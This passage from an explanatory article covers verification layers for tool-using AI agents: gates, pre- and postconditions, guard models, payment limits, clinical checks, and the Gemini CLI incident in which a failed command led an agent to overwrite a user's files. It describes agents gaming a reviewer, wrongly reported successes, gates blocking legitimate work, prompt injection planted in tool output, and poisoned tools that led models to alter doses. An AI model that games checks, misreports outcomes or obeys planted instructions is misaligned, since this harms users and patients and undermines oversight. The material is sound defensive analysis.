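Feedback makes the attempts depend on one another. After a rejection, the agent learns something about what the check accepts, which may differ from what the task requires. Suppose the shop's check rejects any refund without a stated reason. The agent can add "customer request" and pass, even if the amount is still wrong. In the formula, this raises f from one round to the next. If a rejection raised f from 0.125 to 0.5 and left p at 0.1, the share of accepted results that are correct would fall from 46% to 18% in the next round.

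The τ²-bench experiment in *Reinforced Agent* contains a mild case of feedback leading an agent away from its task. Ta and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. With the reviewer, the share caused by broken policies fell from 31% to 18%, but the share caused by excess talk from the agent rose from 10% to 27%. Even allowing for the smaller number of failures, this suggests that excess talk spoiled about 12% of all runs, up from 5%. The reviewer tended to reject replies that contained only a tool call, sometimes because they lacked results that couldn't exist until the tool ran. The agent probably added text to get its calls approved, and the benchmark then counted that text as an error. Nothing suggests that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

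On BFCL, an explicit instruction that a tool call is complete without an answer to the user cut unnecessary review rounds from 23% to 8% of cases. This fix works for unnecessary demands that developers have noticed. Stroebl and colleagues warn that the problem could be more lasting if a model is trained on an imperfect check and learns to exploit its weaknesses, but they did not test this.

A developer can look for the problem with a second check whose results the agent never sees, just as the hidden tests exposed programs that passed only the ordinary ones. The refund agent could receive feedback on its arguments and on the shop's rules, while a separate program compares each accepted plan with the payment service's record. If plans accepted in later rounds fail that comparison more often, the feedback may be the cause, or the later rounds may contain harder cases. Rerunning the same complaints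 with fresh attempts and no feedback would distinguish between these explanations.

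## Verification layers in high-stakes settings

When a wrong action is expensive or permanent, a developer can put checks outside the agent's reasoning, so that they run whatever the model has concluded. There are four places for such a check:

| Place | In the refund shop | Catches | Misses | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Code compares the requested amount with the price paid | A call that breaks a written rule | A permitted call that is wrong, such as $8 instead of $80 | Can block the call |
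| At a preview | An employee sees the proposed refund and approves it | A mistake that a person can recognise from the preview | Wrong data that the preview repeats, or a preview that nobody reads | Blocks the call until someone approves |
| After the call | `list_refunds` shows what the shop paid | A missing, duplicate or wrong-sized refund | An effect that arrives later, or a wrong expected amount | Can stop the next step or start a reversal |
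| Before the final answer | Code compares the message to the customer with the records | A claim that no record supports | A false record | Can hold back the message, but not the payment |

Only the first two can prevent a side effect. A read-back is enough if the shop can reverse the payment, but it comes too late for a drug that a patient has already taken.

A check can also advise the agent instead of blocking it, like the monitors that attached notes to suspicious results and left the decision to the agent. This works well when the check is often wrong and the action can be undone. Blocking makes more sense when the check is precise and the action is permanent, but the agent then needs to know why the action was rejected and how to reach a person.

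A check made before a tool call can be out of date by the time the call runs. If two agents handle the same complaint, both can find no earlier refund and each pay $80. To prevent this, the payment service has to check for earlier refunds and pay in a single operation, or the shop has to lock the order until the payment finishes.

### Rules that reject forbidden writes

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested checks that run before a tool call, using the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids, such as cancelling a booking that isn't eligible. In 78% of a cheap model's observed failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

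The researchers added four gates. Each is a short function that reads the proposed call and the current database:

```
gate(tool, arguments, database) → allow or reject
```

The gates cover cancellations, baggage, changes to the number of passengers, and writes to records that the agent hasn't read. If a gate rejects a call, the tool doesn't run. The agent receives the reason and can try something else.

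With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750 runs. On the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something, it rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other tasks it rose by five percentage points, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26% of tasks, up from 8%.

GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. That result is less certain because the researchers did not repeat it and the confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 points. But the gates rejected calls in 43 of the 250 runs, so the newer model also attempts forbidden writes.

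In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The gate reads the booking record, so what the customer says does not affect it.

The gates also blocked legitimate work. Reddy and colleagues audited the four gates and a fifth candidate, counting a rejection as wrong if the benchmark's reference solution makes the rejected call:

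| Gate | Calls rejected | Rightly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic economy fares (candidate) | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Of the 320 rejections, 63 (20%) were wrong, and the baggage gate caused 40 of those 63. Reddy and colleagues credit almost all the improvement to the cancellation gate, since it was the only one of the five gates whose removal lowered the success rate. But the drop was only 2 points, much less than the total gain of 12, so the gate's share of the improvement is uncertain. Removing any one of the other four raised the success rate by 3 to 6 points.

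A correct rejection doesn't complete the task either. On one task, the agent repeatedly hit the same gate and failed all five attempts. In the retail part of τ²-bench, where the tools already reject forbidden changes, successes fell from 40 to 37 of 64 runs, largely because a programming error in a gate blocked corrected calls. If the payment service already rejects refunds above the price paid, a gate with the same rule adds little protection and is another possible source of bugs.

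The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on a single set of tasks, so the number of wrong rejections on new tasks could be higher. Translating a policy into gates automatically introduces errors of its own. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that does this and then inspects the resulting rules. The system turned an instruction to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the only two tools that could authenticate anyone, so the agent could never have started. Comparing tool names detects such a deadlock in milliseconds, without a model. The inspection also found nine cases in which a rule depended on an argument that the tool doesn't accept, so it would have blocked the tool permanently.

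### Conditions on the call and on the result

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give each tool two conditions:

```
{P} tool {Q}
```

The notation comes from Hoare logic, a 1969 method for proving programs correct. P is a precondition that must hold before the harness may run the tool, and Q is a postcondition that the result must satisfy. ToolGate keeps a list of verified facts and adds a result to it only if Q holds. If Q fails, ToolGate discards the result and tries another suitable tool.

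The team tested it partly on MCP-Universe, a benchmark with real MCP servers. These are GPT-5.2's average success rates over three groups of tasks (navigation, code repositories and finance):

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 36.0% |
| ToolChain*, the best competing method | 51.5% |
| ToolGate without either condition | 37.6% |
| ToolGate without Q | 46.2% |
| ToolGate without P | 52.5% |
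| ToolGate | 57.0% |

Checking results therefore contributed more than checking calls. ToolGate solved only two more of the 33 repository tasks and two more of the 40 finance tasks than ToolChain*, though it also led with three other models.

The conditions rejected 29.4% of all tool calls on this benchmark, 17.6% before the call and 11.8% after it. Invented values were the most common cause before the call (8.4%), and empty results were the most common cause after it (6.3%). This breakdown doesn't show how many rejected results the agent could have used. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the weather in New York and the first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny. Q, the condition checked after the call, also requires the humidity, so ToolGate discards a usable answer and calls a second tool.

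That mistake adds one extra call for a weather report but could cost $80 in the refund shop. If `issue_refund` pays the customer and its reply lacks a field that Q requires, discarding the reply doesn't reverse the payment, and calling a second payment tool would pay the customer again. When a call with a side effect fails its postcondition, the agent should read back the current state or refer the case to a person.

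### A guard that reads the conversation

Code can enforce a rule only if the call and the database contain everything needed to check whether the call complies. Recognising a harmful request, or a call that an outsider has induced, requires interpretation. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained TS-Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model, to do this. Before each call, TS-Guard reads the user's request, the history and the proposed call. It judges whether the request is harmful and whether the call is connected to planted instructions, then rates the call as safe, controversial or unsafe.

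One test used 1,220 calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data that tools return. The published accuracy and recall imply these counts:

| Guard | Unsafe calls caught (of 352) | Safe calls flagged (of 868) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, flags "controversial" and "unsafe" | 352 | 540 |
| TS-Guard, flags "controversial" and "unsafe" | 315 | 64 |
| TS-Guard, flags only "unsafe" | 186 | 7 |

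GPT-4o caught every unsafe call but also flagged 62% of the safe ones, which would make most agents useless. With TS-Guard, treating controversial calls as unsafe catches 129 more unsafe calls but also causes 57 more false alarms.

The team then compared two ways of using TS-Guard with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo. One ended the task when the guard raised an alarm, and the other sent the guard's analysis to the agent so that it could revise the call:

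| | Planted tasks completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Alarm ends the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Alarm sends feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Giving the agent feedback protected it almost as well as ending the task, and let it finish twice as many legitimate tasks. The comparison isn't exact because the version that ended the task also had a separate input filter. With a Qwen model as the agent, feedback had practically no effect on how many legitimate tasks it completed on this benchmark.

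More detailed feedback worked better in another test with planted instructions, where the Qwen agent completed 7% of the planted tasks when it received the full analysis and 26% when it received only the rating. Mou and colleagues note that an agent may not take the feedback into account, so a call that must never happen still needs a rule in code to block it. A later guard, *StepGuard* (2026), adds a training stage meant to narrow the gap between its performance on safe and unsafe calls.

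### Medicine

Clinical agents can now draft prescriptions and order tests. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined whether an agent issues the same order when nothing about the case changes. They ran 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system, five times each with two small models at two levels of randomness.

Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary random sampling was the least consistent combination. It issued an order in at least one run for 43 of the 50 tasks, and for all 43 the orders differed between runs. For 26 tasks it issued an order in only some runs, and for 28 the codes, recorded values or doses differed between runs. The benchmark result was still the same across runs for 22 of the 43 tasks, because the agent failed in every run, each time in a different way.

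Some of the differences were in the address the agent sent the order to. The researchers sent an identical order to two of these addresses on a real copy of the record server. The server created the order at one address and rejected it with an error at the other. MedAgentBench doesn't pass orders on to the server, and it reports success for any order whose text it can parse. An agent that sends an order to the wrong address therefore sees a success message and has no reason to correct the order.

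A real server's error message, or a read-back, would reveal a misdirected order, but either would reveal a wrong dose only if the intended dose were available for comparison. The results also come from weak agents. Both models have fewer than ten billion parameters and ran in compressed form, and Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that a frontier model might show none of this. No task had both success in every run and a change in what the agent ordered. Still, for agents like these, one successful test run is not a good reason to leave later orders unchecked.

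*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) compares three layers of protection for an agent that writes to radiology records. The first relies only on the record system's permissions. The second adds 11 rules, which check, for example, that every cited source exists and belongs to the same patient and examination, and that a forwarded report goes only to authorised recipients. The third adds a language model that reviews every change that has passed the rules. If this reviewer breaks down, the layer blocks the action. Reddy and colleagues instead let a call through if a gate crashes. That avoids needless interruptions in a benchmark, but when an agent handles prescriptions or payments, a broken check should send the case to a person.

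A pilot in Utah shows that a check's value depends on when it happens. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes an agent from Doctronic that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Healthesystems, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before pharmacies receive them, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Fortune (2026) instead gives the first threshold as 250 renewals for each category of medication.

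Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, or about 6.5% of all cases, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. A review before release holds these renewals back, whereas a later review may find them after the patient has started taking the drug.

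### Payments

Payment systems can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes with authorisation limits, which cap what it may do without a person. The refund shop could set three:

1. The refunds on an order may never exceed the price paid.
2. An employee must approve any refund above $100.
3. The agent may refund at most $2,000 a day.

The cap at the price paid would stop a second $80 refund on order 1042. The approval rule has a gap, because an agent could refund a $300 order in three payments of $100 without asking anyone. The shop can close it by applying the $100 limit to the total refunded on an order instead of to each payment. The third limit covers mistakes repeated across many orders, such as those caused by a corrupted price list. Even if every refund in a day were wrong, the shop would lose no more than $2,000.

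Limits cap the size of an error but don't check whether a refund is right. The $50 refund based on a stale record is within all three. A confirmation step can catch it only if the preview includes something besides the agent's own view. An employee who reads "Refund $50 on order 1042" has no reason to object. If the preview also shows that the customer is owed a full refund and that the payment service recorded $80, the mistake is obvious.

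An approval should cover one exact call, including the amount and the receiving account. If the agent changes either, it needs a new approval. The harness should also recheck the order just before paying, because a colleague may have issued a refund while the request was pending.

The shop's confirmation is needed as well as the customer's, because a customer's "yes" shows only that they want the money, not that the rules allow it. In the airline task with the dishonest customer, the customer's confirmation would have approved the forbidden cancellation.

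### A lost directory

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, had destroyed his files. He had asked it to rename a directory and move its contents into a new one inside it. An account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and a description by Red Hot Cyber give this sequence:

1. The agent noted that it couldn't rename the directory it was working in, and proposed creating a new directory and moving the files there.
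2. It ran the command to create the directory. The command failed, but the agent continued as if the directory existed.
3. It moved the files to the missing directory. Windows raised no error and simply renamed them.
4. Each renamed file replaced the one before it.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, all but one of the files were overwritten, and attempts to restore them reportedly failed. This account is based on Gupta's own report, and a single case can't show how often agents do this.

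Several simple checks could have prevented the loss. A rule could have rejected any move to a directory that doesn't exist, or any move that would overwrite a file. A preview of the old and new names would have shown that many files were about to receive the same name. Listing the directory after the failed command would have revealed the problem before any file moved. Even a read-back after the first move would have been early enough, since that move only renamed a file and no file was destroyed until the second. Checking the agent's final message could have made the report accurate, but it would not have saved the files.

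A backup protects even against errors that nobody has thought to check for. It has to be stored where the agent can't write, or a faulty command could destroy it along with the original data.

### When two checks miss the same error

Adding a second check seems to make a system much safer. If the first check misses a share m₁ of errors, the share that gets past both is:

```
missed by both = m₁ × (share of those errors that the second check also misses)
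```

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second check misses 10% of what the first let through, so 1% of errors pass both, or 10 out of 1,000 wrong refunds. If they miss exactly the same errors, 10% pass both, or 100 out of 1,000, and the second check adds nothing. If the second check is better at catching the errors the first misses than at catching errors in general, fewer than 1% pass both, and none do if the two checks never miss the same error.

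Most real pairs of checks probably miss between 1% and 10% of errors. Suppose 5% of errors are invisible to every check because they come from a stale record, and each check independently misses about 5.3% of the rest, so that each again misses 10% in total. Two checks together then miss 5.3% of all errors, five times as many as they would if their misses were fully independent. A third check of the same kind lowers the figure to 5.0%, and adding more cannot bring it below 5%.

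The stale $50 record shows that four layers can give no more protection than one. If the gate, the preview, the read-back and the check of the final message all take the expected amount from `get_order`, the wrong refund passes all four. A developer should therefore find out where each check gets its facts before relying on the number of checks.

The 91% agreement in Utah should be read with the same caution. The physicians judged each renewal from information the agent had gathered, so both agent and physician could miss something the patient never mentioned. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the health record held by the patient's usual provider. That record could make the review more independent if it is current and complete.

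A person and a model may miss partly different errors. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested both on 91 prescribing errors in invented cases. A pharmacist working with a language model did best overall and was 1.5 times as accurate as a pharmacist alone on errors that could do serious harm. But even two different reviewers can miss many errors, and this pair missed about 39% of the total.

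### False alarms, approval fatigue and delay

Each added layer also increases false alarms. If each check independently rejects 5% of good calls, two checks together reject 9.75% and four reject 18.5%. A developer who adds layers to catch rare errors may therefore stop far more good refunds than bad ones.

False alarms also wear down the people who handle them. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, and a check flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 refunds, it flags 9 wrong ones and about 50 right ones, so roughly five alarms in six are false. An employee who notices this may begin to approve flagged refunds without reading them. If the employee does this for nine alarms in ten, they stop only about one of the ten wrong refunds, although the check flags nine of them.

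Hospitals have long dealt with alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites studies in which clinicians overrode more than 90% of medication warnings, and describes how overriding can become a habit that makes them miss true warnings. A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue by itself, since clinicians are right to override false alarms.

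Mostly sound warnings can also go unheeded, leaving questionable decisions in place. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in which a language model advised clinicians rather than AI agents. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 92% of its outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered only 28% of the clinicians' decisions justified.

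The shop can protect its employees' attention by asking for approval only where a mistake would be costly or permanent. It can also measure how well the approval step catches mistakes by mixing a few deliberately wrong requests into the queue and counting how many the employees reject. These test requests should move no money if approved.

A check can become stricter without anyone intending it. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that tests a mental-health chatbot's answers against rules written by clinicians. One revision raised the share of blocked answers from 6% to 16% on borderline prompts from a test of excessive refusal. Most of the rise came from a change in how the system extracted facts from the text. A developer therefore needs to measure false alarms again after every change, even one that doesn't change the rules'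 purpose.

Delay varies with the kind of check. The airline gates make no model calls. TS-Guard takes 1.36 seconds per check, which adds about 14 seconds to a task with ten calls. A more elaborate guard in the same comparison takes 8.75 seconds per check and would add about 88 seconds to the same task. A person may take hours. The refund customer can usually wait that long, but a patient who needs a drug today may not be able to.

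### When the tool is dishonest

Some of the information these checks depend on comes from tools that may be faulty or under an attacker's control. A compromised tool can report a success that never happened or put instructions for the agent in an error message. Models often fail to notice such tampering. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, models chose a clinical guideline with missing warnings, deleted allergy information or altered doses in 56% of 5,332 evaluations.

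A tool's own report can't be the only evidence that an action worked. In the refund shop, `issue_refund` and `list_refunds` may run on the same server, and whoever controls that server can make them agree even if no refund was made. An independent check has to read the refund's status from the payment service or the bank, using credentials that the server doesn't hold.

An error message can help the agent understand a failure, but it should never expand what the agent is allowed to do. If `issue_refund` reports that the refund failed and that the $80 must go to a different account, a guard model would read the same message and could be misled too. A rule in code that allows refunds only to the account that paid would reject the transfer, however convincing the message was.
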